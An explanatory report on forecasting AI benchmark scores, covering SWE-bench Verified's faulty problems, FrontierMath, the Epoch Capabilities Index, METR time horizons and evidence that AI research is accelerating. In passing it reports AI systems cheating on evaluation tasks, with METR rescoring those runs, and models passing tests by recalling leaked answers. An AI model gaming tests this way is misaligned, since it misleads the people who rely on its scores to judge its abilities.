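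Predicting scores directly from release dates with a logistic curve gave a typical error of 12.5 percentage points. The best method, with an error of 8.2 points, extended a straight-line trend in general ability, measured by a summary of results on other tests, and then used a logistic curve to convert ability into a score. Measuring ability instead by a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers, gave an error of 9.5 points.

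These errors are large, given that some of the test periods lasted only two months. They are also rough estimates, because few models in each group had set a record.

Pimpale and colleagues then forecast January 2026 scores on three of the benchmarks in the AI Digest survey. They used the Chatbot Arena method because Chatbot Arena ratings were available for almost all leading models. For SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, they made one forecast for a simple set-up and another for the best software that anyone had built around a model. The software can make a large difference to the score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with their simple tools and 62% with the best public ones.

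The survey asked for the best score by any system, so for those two tests the second forecast is the fairer comparison. The RE-Bench forecast could use only results from METR, which had not tried hard to get the highest scores from the models.

| Benchmark | Forecast for January 2026 | Best score at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.13 (five of the seven tasks) |

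The forecast was 6 points too high for SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low for Cybench. On RE-Bench, AI systems improved much more than predicted. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low because most of their data came from before "reasoning" models, which use extra computing power on each answer. That probably explains part of the error on Cybench and RE-Bench. They had assumed a ceiling of 100% for SWE-bench Verified, which raises a forecast.

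Their forecasts of when systems would reach a given score had very wide ranges. They expected a score of 1 on RE-Bench around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. The actual date fell near the early end of that interval. For 90% on SWE-bench Verified, their best guess was March 2026, with an interval from October 2025 to September 2027. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview passed that mark in April 2026 with 93.9%, so the forecast was about a month off.

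### What to do after a jump

A logistic curve rises smoothly, but a record score rises in jumps, when someone announces a better result. OpenAI's o3 raised the best reported FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24% within weeks of the benchmark's release. The ratio of the share of problems solved to the share unsolved grew 15-fold. A forecaster who took that as the new monthly rate would have predicted a score of more than 98% after two more months.

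Such a jump may be partly an artifact of sparse data. Ruan and colleagues note that a smooth but steep curve can look like a sudden break when researchers have only five models spread over a huge range of computing power. FrontierMath had an even shorter record of scores. But even Epoch AI's lower measurement of o3 was far above 2%, and forecasters had to interpret it.

AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) compares the survey's answers before and after the announcement. Before it, the median forecast for the end of 2025 was lower than the score o3 had already reached by the end of 2024. According to Epoch AI, this earlier median was about 30 points below the eventual result of 40.7% and the later one was about 10 points above it, which puts them near 10% and 50%. The overall median of 40% was very close to the result, but it combines forecasts that were much too low with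 forecasts that were somewhat too high.

Epoch AI's reviewer says he was among those who updated too much. A jump can mean that the whole curve has moved up, that it has become steeper, or both. In this case it mostly moved up. As the score rose from 24% to 40.7% over the next year, the ratio of correct to incorrect answers grew by a factor of about 2.2, compared with 15 in the weeks before. It would have been safer to start from the new score and assume much slower growth.

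The 2026 jump on SWE-bench Verified is a similar case. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8% in February, and Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% two months later. *How good is Mythos?*, which compares the model with recent trends, found it only a month or two ahead on many high-quality benchmarks, so looking at SWE-bench Verified alone could have wrongly suggested that AI progress had suddenly sped up. Mythos was about three months ahead on SWE-bench Pro, the newer coding test, but the analysis raises the possibility that it had memorized some of the answers.

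### Why SWE-bench Verified stalled near 80%

Forecasters in the 2025 survey expected SWE-bench Verified to be nearly saturated by the end of the year, with a median forecast of 88%. Some argued that scores climb quickly once they reach the steep part of the S-curve, and they thought the best score was already 72%. But a logistic curve is steepest at half its ceiling, so if the ceiling is 90%, a score of 72% is rising at less than two-thirds of its top speed and slows further with every point gained.

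The score at the end of the year was 80.9%, and people disagreed about why it wasn't higher. Epoch AI's reviewer doubted that faulty questions were the cause, because the estimated ceiling was at least 90% and 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model in Epoch AI's runs. He thought the models might still fail on some problems, or the result might be chance.

OpenAI selected the 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems, or about 82. In one case, the automatic tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that was not in the problem description, so a programmer could fix the bug correctly and still fail. Other tests checked for features that the description had not mentioned.

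OpenAI chose problems that a strong model had struggled with, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. But the 82 faulty problems are 16% of the full set of 500. If no model could solve them, the maximum score would be about 84%, just above the score at which progress had slowed.

A system can pass a faulty test if it has already learned what the test requires, and OpenAI found that this was happening. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, GPT-5.2 referred to a later version's release notes, which mentioned a setting that the hidden tests required. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce original fixes or details of the problem descriptions from memory.

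OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test in February 2026. Within two months, Claude Mythos Preview had scored 93.9%. OpenAI's audit found faults in 82 of the test's 500 problems, leaving 418 with no known fault. If Anthropic tested the model on all 500, it solved about 470, including at least 50 of the faulty ones.

The 84% ceiling was evidently not a hard limit. Most likely, a system can solve many of the faulty problems if it guesses the unstated requirement or has seen the solution. The published scores don't show how much each contributed.

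Different ceilings would have led to different forecasts for 2026. The best eligible score was 62% in December 2024 and 80.9% a year later. A logistic curve through those two points gives the following for December 2026:

| Assumed ceiling | Forecast for December 2026 |
|---|---|
| 84% | 84% |
| 92.5% | 89% |
| 100% | 92% |

The actual score was above all three by April. A forecaster who lowered the ceiling after reading OpenAI's audit would have done worse than one who ignored the faulty questions. This is a reason to treat an estimated ceiling as uncertain, particularly on a public test whose answers may be in models' training data.

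Changes in the testing set-up can also distort the curve. Epoch AI upgraded its software, test environments and limits for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, and models' scores improved significantly. A line drawn from the old results to the new ones would overstate the models' progress. Epoch AI retested key models and shows only the newer results by default.

When scores on a test are close to the ceiling, further progress may appear as greater efficiency. Anthropic considered BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, close to saturation when Claude Mythos Preview scored 86.9%, compared with 83.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview used about a fifth as much text per task. Leaked answers also affected the results. Without web access or time to reason, Mythos Preview got 24% of the questions right. Anthropic thinks a better upper limit on how much it had memorized is probably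 15%, the share it answered correctly in short responses.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US non-profit, has moved its public dashboard to SWE-bench Pro. The test has 731 public tasks in four programming languages, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. After such a switch, forecasters have to start again with a short history of scores and an unknown ceiling. OpenAI has already found some leaked problems in the new test too, although they were rarer than in the old one and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word.

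### How FrontierMath's hardest tier filled up

Scores on FrontierMath's fourth tier rose much faster. The best score was about 5% when Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had scored 98% (97.6% before rounding). The ratio of solved to unsolved problems had grown about 770-fold in 14 months. Epoch AI revised the problem set between the two scores, so they are not strictly comparable, but correcting some problems can't account for a rise of more than 90 percentage points.

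The growth rate on the easier tiers would have been a very poor guide to the fourth tier. At the rate those scores rose during 2025 after o3, the fourth tier would have reached about 12% by September 2026. The fourth tier's own early results were more informative. GPT-5 Pro solved six of its 48 problems in October 2025, and a logistic curve through that score and the 5% at launch gives about 85% for September 2026. But the forecast would have been 68% if the model had solved five problems, and 93% if it had solved seven.

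OpenAI had access to 28 of the original 48 problems and their solutions, but early evidence suggests that its models did not benefit. GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems at least once, and five of those were among the 20 that Epoch AI had kept back. A model that relied on the solutions OpenAI had should have done better on the other 28.

Traders expected a large rise in 2026, but the actual rise was much larger. Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* copies the survey's question for the end of 2026. In May or earlier, traders gave a 57% chance to a score between 60% and 80%, and only 4% to a score of 90% or more. GPT-6 Astra's result decided the question in September, unless the judge rules it ineligible.

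## Forecasting with a combined index of many benchmarks

FrontierMath's fourth tier was useful to forecasters for just over a year. A combined index like the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts easy and hard tests on one scale, so a forecaster can extend one long trend instead of several short ones.

### How the index works

The method behind the ECI comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They rate AI systems and tests on the same scale, much as a chess website rates both players and puzzles. Each AI system m has a capability, C_m. Each benchmark b has a difficulty, D_b, and a slope, α_b. The system's expected score on the benchmark is:

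score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α_b(C_m − D_b)))

The score follows the same logistic curve as before, with capability in place of the date. A system whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the slope is 1, a system should score 88% when its capability is two units above the difficulty and 12% when it is two units below. The slope is steep when a benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard, because a small gain in capability then lets a system solve most of them.

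Old and new systems have often taken no test in common, but other systems can link them. Suppose three systems have these scores:

| | Easy test | Middle test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 50% | 12% | not tested |
| System B | not tested | 88% | 27% |
| System C | not tested | not tested | 73% |

For simplicity, suppose every slope is 1 and the easy test's difficulty is 0. System A scored 50% on the easy test, so its capability is also 0. It scored 12% on the middle test, so that test's difficulty is 2. System B scored 88% on the middle test, so its capability is 4, and it scored 27% on the hard test, so that test's difficulty is 5. System C's score on the hard test then puts its capability at 6, six units above System A's, although the two systems have never taken the same test. The formula also predicts that System A would score about 0.7% on the hard test.

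Real scores are noisier, and nobody knows the slopes in advance. Ho and colleagues took 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks and used a computer to search for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that brought the predicted scores closest to the actual ones. They required scores on at least four benchmarks per model so that each model had enough links to the others.

The links are weakest when scores are close to 0% or 100%. With a slope of 1, a system four units above a test's difficulty should score 98%, and one six units above it should score 99.8%, so their scores barely differ. At the other extreme, few systems do well on the newest tests, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates how hard those tests are.

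The scale is arbitrary because adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, as does multiplying them all by a constant and dividing the slopes by it. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. In the paper's original units, these models had capabilities of 1.81 and 2.65, so one original unit equals about 24 ECI points.

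The two anchor models' scores are fixed. GPT-5 is one of them, so if new results suggested that it was better than researchers had thought, it would stay at 150 and other models' scores would change. Epoch AI says that a 10-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but that a score has no meaning without another to compare it with. When the index launched, about five points corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon.

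One number can't describe everything a system can do. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the formula explained an average of 71% of the variation in scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test that involves images. Gemini models showed the reverse pattern. The index also depends on which benchmarks it includes. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence, even though the questions would be the same.

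### Turning an index forecast into a test score

Ajeya Cotra used the index for her forecasts in January 2026. The best score was then 154 and had recently been rising by about 15 points a year, so she expected it to be 169 at the end of 2026. An ECI of 169 implied a score of roughly 85% on the three original tiers of FrontierMath.

The second step uses the benchmark's own logistic curve, which Epoch AI fits to all the systems that have both an ECI and a score on that benchmark. A simpler version needs only two points. At the end of 2025, the best FrontierMath score was 40.7% and the best ECI was about 154. On a logistic curve through that point and Cotra's 85% at an ECI of 169, the ratio of solved to unsolved problems doubles with every five points of ECI. The ratio starts at about 0.69, and three doublings raise it to 5.5, which is a score of 85%.

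| ECI | FrontierMath score on this curve |
|---|---|
| 154 | 41% |
| 160 | 61% |
| 165 | 76% |
| 169 | 85% |
| 174 | 92% |

An error in the index forecast matters less as scores approach the test's maximum. Forecasting the index five points too low would make the predicted score about 18 percentage points too low in the middle of this curve, but only 7 too low between index values of 169 and 174.

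The curve also assumes that a perfect system could score 100%. The faulty problems in FrontierMath's first version made that impossible, so a forecast of 85% makes sense only for a corrected version. Ho and colleagues mention that faulty questions can hold scores below 100%, but their basic formula does not account for this.

The conversion also depends on which company holds the record. A Claude model and a Gemini model with the same ECI can have quite different scores on the same test. Epoch AI publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, which partly solve this problem. A model with a general ECI of 155 may have a mathematics ECI of 160, which means it does as well on mathematics tests as a typical model with a general ECI of 160. For FrontierMath, it is better to extrapolate the mathematics ECI, provided that enough models have one. Epoch AI calculates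 a model's index for a subject only if the model scores between 5% and 95% on at least two tests in that subject.

### The 2026 forecasts and the scores so far

Traders on Manifold expected somewhat more progress than Cotra did. In late March 2026 they gave a 33% chance to a final score of 175 or more, a 29% chance to a score between 170 and 175, and a 21% chance to the next range down. By 19 April they had raised the chance of 175 or more to 45%. If the probability is spread evenly within each range, the median rose from about 172 to about 174.

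Epoch AI reported on 11 November that Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic had released two days earlier, scored 174. The previous record was 169, set by GPT-6 Astra.

| Forecast of the highest ECI at the end of 2026 | Value |
|---|---|
| 154 plus Ho and colleagues' long-run trend of 13 points a year | 167 |
| Cotra, January | 169 |
| Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models, September | 170 (90% interval 166 to 176) |
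| Manifold, late March (median) | about 172 |
| Manifold, mid-April (median) | about 174 |
| Highest score reported by 11 November | 174 |

The final score can still rise before the year ends. Cotra's forecast is already at least five points too low, which is about a third of the yearly growth she expected. The range traders considered most likely at both dates, 170 to 175, contains the current score, but one more point would move it into the next range.

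A forecaster looking at the scores in late summer would probably have expected a lower score. Claude Fable 5 reached 162.5 in June, and no model had beaten it in the data that Epoch AI downloaded on 1 September. By then the frontier was almost three points below the trend line. Adding four months of growth at 14 points a year to the best score gave about 167 for the end of 2026. The trend line gave 170 and was closer, because it used two years of records rather than only the latest one.

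Epoch AI's trend line gave a score of about 168 for 9 November, with a 90% interval for a new record of roughly 164 to 174. Claude Fable 5.2's score was right at the top of that interval. About one new record in 20 should land above the interval even if the trend hasn't changed, so the score is only weak evidence of faster progress.

### Why the trend itself keeps changing

Epoch AI first reported that the frontier rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterward. It now estimates 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and 14 for reasoning models, and dates the change to September 2024. In both accounts the pace roughly doubled, but they differ on when this happened and what kind of change it was.

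Much of the difference probably comes from the shape of the fitted line. Ho and colleagues also found a break in April 2024, using a line with a single bend, which can get steeper but can't jump. Its slopes before and after the break were 0.352 and 0.689 units a year, or about 8 and 16 ECI points. Epoch AI's newer analysis fits two unconnected lines. The line for reasoning models starts at 137.3 on 12 September 2024, when the other line is at about 132.6. If reasoning models brought a sudden gain of almost five points, a single bent line has to steepen months earlier to reach them.

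The starting date also matters. The newer analysis begins with GPT-4 in March 2023, whereas Epoch AI's two previous ones went further back. A much weaker model at the start would make the early part of the line steeper, so leaving out such models may be why the earlier rate fell from 8 points a year to 6.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date. The researchers fitted each curve to early data, predicted the next six months, then repeated this with one more observation added each time. They tested the curves on the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests and an index based on WeirdML, a set of machine learning problems. Fitting two separate straight lines did best overall on the first three measures. Several curves that steepen continuously did almost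 as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate. The forecasts from these curves are similar for next spring but differ for 2030.

The researchers also had to decide which models to include. If they fit a line only to record-breaking models, frequent releases by a company can make progress look faster because small improvements count as separate records. They repeated the analysis with other selections, such as the main numbered releases from three large developers and the best score available on each day, and reached the same broad conclusions.

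They found no acceleration on WeirdML, which gives a system five attempts to submit working code and doesn't allow outside tools. Developers have not trained much for this setting. The three measures that did speed up rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily use reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful attempts. However, the WeirdML data cover only about a year before reasoning models, so a speed-up would be hard to detect.

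### Past scores move when the index is recalculated

Comparing Ho and colleagues' figures from December 2025, converted to ECI points, with Epoch AI's data from September 2026 shows how far old scores can shift as new results come in:

| Model | December 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 138.3 | 136.6 |
| o1 | 141.2 | 142.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 140.7 | 143.0 |
| o3 | 146.7 | 147.1 |
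| GPT-5 | 150 | 150 |

Some of these differences may arise because the analyses counted different settings of the same model, but they are large enough to affect a forecast. The line for reasoning models begins with o1-mini, which was released eleven months before GPT-5. Between those two releases, the older figures imply growth of about 13 points a year and the newer ones about 15, although neither model had changed.

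Revisions to a combined index can affect a forecast even when the models stay in the same order. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimated how fast the price of AI services falls after accounting for model quality, using a capability scale similar to the ECI. Leaving out benchmarks with signs of contamination barely altered the ranking of models, with an agreement of 0.998 out of 1. But it shifted the estimated price trend by 0.49 log points a year, when the main estimate was a fall of 0.73. The trend shifted because a growth rate depends on the distances between models, which had changed.

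In November 2026 Epoch AI also changed the statistical method. Previously it calculated the single set of capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fitted the scores, then repeated the calculation on 500 resampled versions of the data to estimate the uncertainty. The new method is Bayesian. It starts with a range of plausible values for each unknown number and uses the test scores to narrow that range, which gives a probability distribution over each model's possible capabilities.

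This makes comparisons between models easier to interpret. Epoch AI can now estimate a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, and a 99% probability that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Barry also cites better-justified estimates of uncertainty as a reason for the change. The change moved scores for models stronger than GPT-4 by about one point on average, much less than the six points by which Claude Fable 5.2 beat the old trend line.

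Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, criticizes how the new method handles perfect scores. A logistic curve never reaches 100%, so a perfect score taken literally would imply infinite capability, and the analyst has to replace it with a slightly lower score. With a slope of 1, replacing it with 99% places a system 4.6 units above the test's difficulty, and replacing it with 99.9% places it 6.9 units above. This choice will matter more as the best systems get perfect scores on more tests.

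### Has progress sped up a second time?

Epoch AI called Claude Fable 5.2's score "just one data point". METR had seen many more of Anthropic's results, including some for unreleased models. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did before October 2025.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and the use of AI. The main measurement comes from the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the index. Since October 2025 it has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

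Other reasonable ways of setting up the analysis gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR's overall judgement covers only well-specified tasks, and it would not be surprised if the true speed-up were nearer 1.3 or 3.

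METR guesses that AI itself accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, although it thinks other causes probably contributed when the speed-up began in late 2025. Readers can't check this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

The cause of faster progress also matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which has a threshold for progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research, provided that AI is plausibly the reason. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but says those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

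Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, accepts that AI is the main cause and works out what this would imply. She is employed by METR but did not work on the assessment. Progress comes from both better methods and more computing power, so if computing power grows as before, methods must improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, the improvement in methods grows with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold gain requires four to nine times as much labour. She raises this to about ten times today, because faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12.

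If Cotra is right, a straight line is the wrong forecast for 2027. Better models would speed up research, which would produce better models sooner, and the curve would keep getting steeper.

A single large gain from Anthropic's Mythos models, followed by progress at the old rate, could also explain part of the data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considers this a valid reading of the public models but thinks the unreleased ones rule it out. Adding recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

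dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump combined with a smaller speed-up, of 1.63 times, also matched it well. Two of the internal models on the chart have the same dates as public ones and differ from them by less than two points. They are probably versions of the same underlying models, so the chart contains fewer independent observations than it appears to.

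### One speed-up at each company?

The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, accepts that Anthropic sped up but doubts that coding agents were the reason. Separating the scores by company shows that the 2024 break was mainly an acceleration at OpenAI, which led the industry at the time. Anthropic's models show no break in 2024 but do show one of about the same size in late 2025, which appears in both the ordinary ECI and Anthropic's internal version.

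On this reading, each company has doubled its pace once. The usual explanation for OpenAI's speed-up was large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. Nobody credited coding agents, because they were not good enough in 2024, and nostalgebraist asks whether Anthropic's speed-up a year later also came from reinforcement learning.

Epoch AI's published scores allow a rough check. For Anthropic, the comparison below runs from Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025), and then to Claude Fable 5.2. For OpenAI, it runs from o1-mini (September 2024) to GPT-5 Pro (October 2025), and then to GPT-6 Astra (September 2026).

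| | ECI points a year until autumn 2025 | ECI points a year since then |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 13 | 24 |
| OpenAI | 13 | 20 |
| Best model from any company | 13 | 22 |

Anthropic's speed-up is clear whether the dividing point is Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Claude Opus 4.5. OpenAI's figures are harder to interpret. They suggest that it has sped up again too, which would count against nostalgebraist's explanation, but GPT-5 Pro, the dividing point, was barely better than GPT-5. If the dividing point is instead GPT-5.2 Pro, released two months later, OpenAI's rates are 15 and 18 points a year, and the difference could easily be noise.

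The result for the whole industry depends heavily on Claude Fable 5.2. By 1 September 2026 the best score had risen only 12 points since GPT-5 Pro, or 13 to 14 a year, with no sign of a second acceleration. Part of Anthropic's gain was catching up, because its best model in early October 2025 was more than three points behind OpenAI's. This may be one reason METR found a smaller speed-up when it included every developer.

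More scores from OpenAI and Google DeepMind would help most in explaining Anthropic's acceleration. Their researchers also work with AI agents, so if agents caused the acceleration, both companies should be speeding up for a second time, though later if their agents were weaker. If the cause was reinforcement learning that Anthropic adopted late, OpenAI should stay close to its trend line from 2024. An analyst would have to fit a separate trend to each company's models and avoid counting several versions of one model as independent evidence.

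The shape of Anthropic's curve over the next year can also help distinguish between the two explanations. A late benefit from reinforcement learning should produce a steeper but roughly straight line, like OpenAI's after 2024, whereas Cotra's argument implies a line that keeps getting steeper. A few months of scores won't be enough to tell which is right. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, their method usually detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months, but it also reported an acceleration 38% of the time, on average, when there was none.

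Anthropic's internal records could settle more of the question than the index can. If its spending on reinforcement learning rose sharply in autumn 2025, before its researchers were getting much help from agents, nostalgebraist's explanation becomes more likely. Faster progress in pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict text, would make it less likely, because more reinforcement learning would not explain that progress. METR saw data on both kinds of training, but its public report omits most of the evidence for its conclusion. Outsiders can instead look at tests like WeirdML, which developers have not targeted with reinforcement learning. If AI is speeding up research in general, Anthropic's scores should start to rise faster on these tests too.

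## Forecasting the length of tasks AI can complete

METR's time horizon is easier to picture than an ECI score because it is measured in human working time. Claude Opus 4.5, the record holder at the end of 2025, had a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, so METR expected it to succeed at about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person that long. Forecasters have therefore relied heavily on this measure to predict when AI systems could take over days or weeks of work.

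### From human working time to a time horizon

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures a task's length by timing people. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years of experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI systems, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which gives one very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. For example, if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4).

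Each AI system then attempts every task six times. METR's staff look for runs in which the system got a high score by cheating, and rescore them. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time:

success(h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(log H − log h)))

Here h is the time a person needs, H is the 50% time horizon, and k determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from eight hours to 16.

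Suppose a system has a 50% horizon of eight hours and an 80% horizon of one hour. Those two points fix the curve, with k = 2/3 when the logarithms are natural ones:

| Time a person needs | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 91% |
| 1 hour | 80% |
| 8 hours | 50% |
| 64 hours | 20% |

An eightfold gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is realistic. In April 2026, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, while Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon was about 12 hours. On the same curve, the 99% horizon would be half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

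An AI system's time horizon measures how hard a task it can complete, based on how long the task takes people. People often misread it as the time the system can work on its own, but AI systems are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A system also doesn't necessarily have a 50% chance of success on each task at its horizon. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

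An eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can do a day of anyone's job. METR's contractors have never seen the project before, so their times are closer to a new employee's than to those of someone who knows the code. The tasks also have clear instructions and results that a computer can check. METR found that AI systems did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that extrapolated horizons are far longer than those AI companies have measured on their own staff's work.

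### How much the doubling time matters

If the horizon doubles at a constant rate, its value after t months is:

H(t) = H0 × 2^(t/d)

H0 is the starting horizon and d is the doubling time in months. With a doubling time of four months, the horizon doubles three times in a year, so Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes would grow eightfold, to about 39 hours.

| Doubling time | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
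|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 8.7 hours | 16 hours | 52 hours |
| 4 months | 14 hours | 39 hours | 308 hours |
| 3.6 months | 15 hours | 49 hours | 489 hours |

METR originally estimated that the length of tasks AI can complete doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025, but since 2023 it has doubled roughly every four months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives a November 2026 figure of 3.6 months, which it attributes to a report by The Information. With a seven-month doubling time, the forecast is two working days after one year and just over a week after two. With a 3.6-month doubling time, it is more than a working week after one year and about three months after two.

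An error in the starting value, by contrast, changes every later forecast by the same percentage. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 by 11%, to 5 hours 20 minutes, after METR expanded its set of tasks. The confidence interval still ran from 2.8 to 12 hours. With a four-month doubling time, that range alone produces forecasts from 23 to 97 hours for a year later.

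The doubling time depends on the period and on the tasks:

| Models included | 170 original tasks | 228 tasks in the expanded set |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The expanded task set made recent growth look faster because it lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. METR had to reuse the old estimates for the earliest models when it calculated the doubling time over the longest period, which helps explain why that figure didn't change. Someone who started from Claude Opus 4.5's original score and used the 89-day doubling time would have forecast a score of 84 hours a year later.

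Recent trends can also mislead in the other direction. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalled reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours. He put the doubling time at about 135 days so far that year, compared with 185 in 2024. Models reached an eight-hour horizon about six months after GPT-5's release.

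The 2026 AI Digest survey includes a question about the doubling time itself. According to a trader on Manifold, the organizers take the models that set a record on release during the 12 months up to the latest record, fit a straight line to the logarithms of their horizons, and convert its slope into a doubling time. When Claude Opus 4.6 was the latest record holder, this gave 3.7 months. The slope also depends on when the earlier records were set, so a forecaster could predict the December horizon correctly and still get the doubling time wrong. In early 2026, traders' median forecast was about 3.9 months, and they gave an 18% chance that the result would be below three months.

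### Two forecasts that events overtook

In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the longest 50% horizon METR reported by the end of the year would be 24 hours. She gave 15 hours as her 20th percentile and about 40 as her 80th, although she doubted that METR would be able to measure a horizon that long. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours, and she added a few hours because growth seemed to have sped up.

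METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its results on 20 February. By March, after METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, the model's estimated time horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Anthropic had released the model only two and a half months after Claude Opus 4.5. Cotra (2026) concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecasts for software engineering already looked much too conservative. Just one more doubling from 12 hours in ten months would reach her median forecast.

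She didn't take the 12 hours literally, and the interval also allowed for almost no progress since Claude Opus 4.5. She found the results on individual tasks more persuasive. METR estimated that 19 of the software engineering tasks in its set would take people more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. She also cited AI agents that had written a web browser and a C compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months. Her new guess was more than 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it. Going from 12 hours to 100 in that time requires a doubling about every 3.3 months.

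The expert panel's forecasts for the 80% horizon did no better. The medians for the end of 2026 were between 3 and 3.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Claude Mythos. This was more than double the 1.5-hour baseline respondents had seen, and above the public's median with almost eight months of the year left.

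The experts' short-term forecast, growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between late April and December, implies a doubling time of about seven months, the same as METR's original trend. But their median date for an 80% horizon of eight hours was 2030. Going from 3.4 to eight hours takes about one and a quarter doublings, so the two medians together imply that the doubling time would lengthen to between two and three years. Few experts may have held exactly that view, because the median for each question can come from different people. Still, even at the old seven-month rate, growth from the Mythos result would reach eight hours in early 2027.

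### Why long horizons are hard to measure

METR can estimate the task length at which a system succeeds half the time only if the system fails often enough on tasks around that length. In its expanded set, 31 of the 228 tasks would take people eight hours or more, up from 14 in the original. When a system solves most of those, very different curves fit its results about equally well. This is why the top of Claude Opus 4.6's interval is more than five times the central estimate. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the expanded set as nearly saturated, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable when it added the Mythos preview in May.

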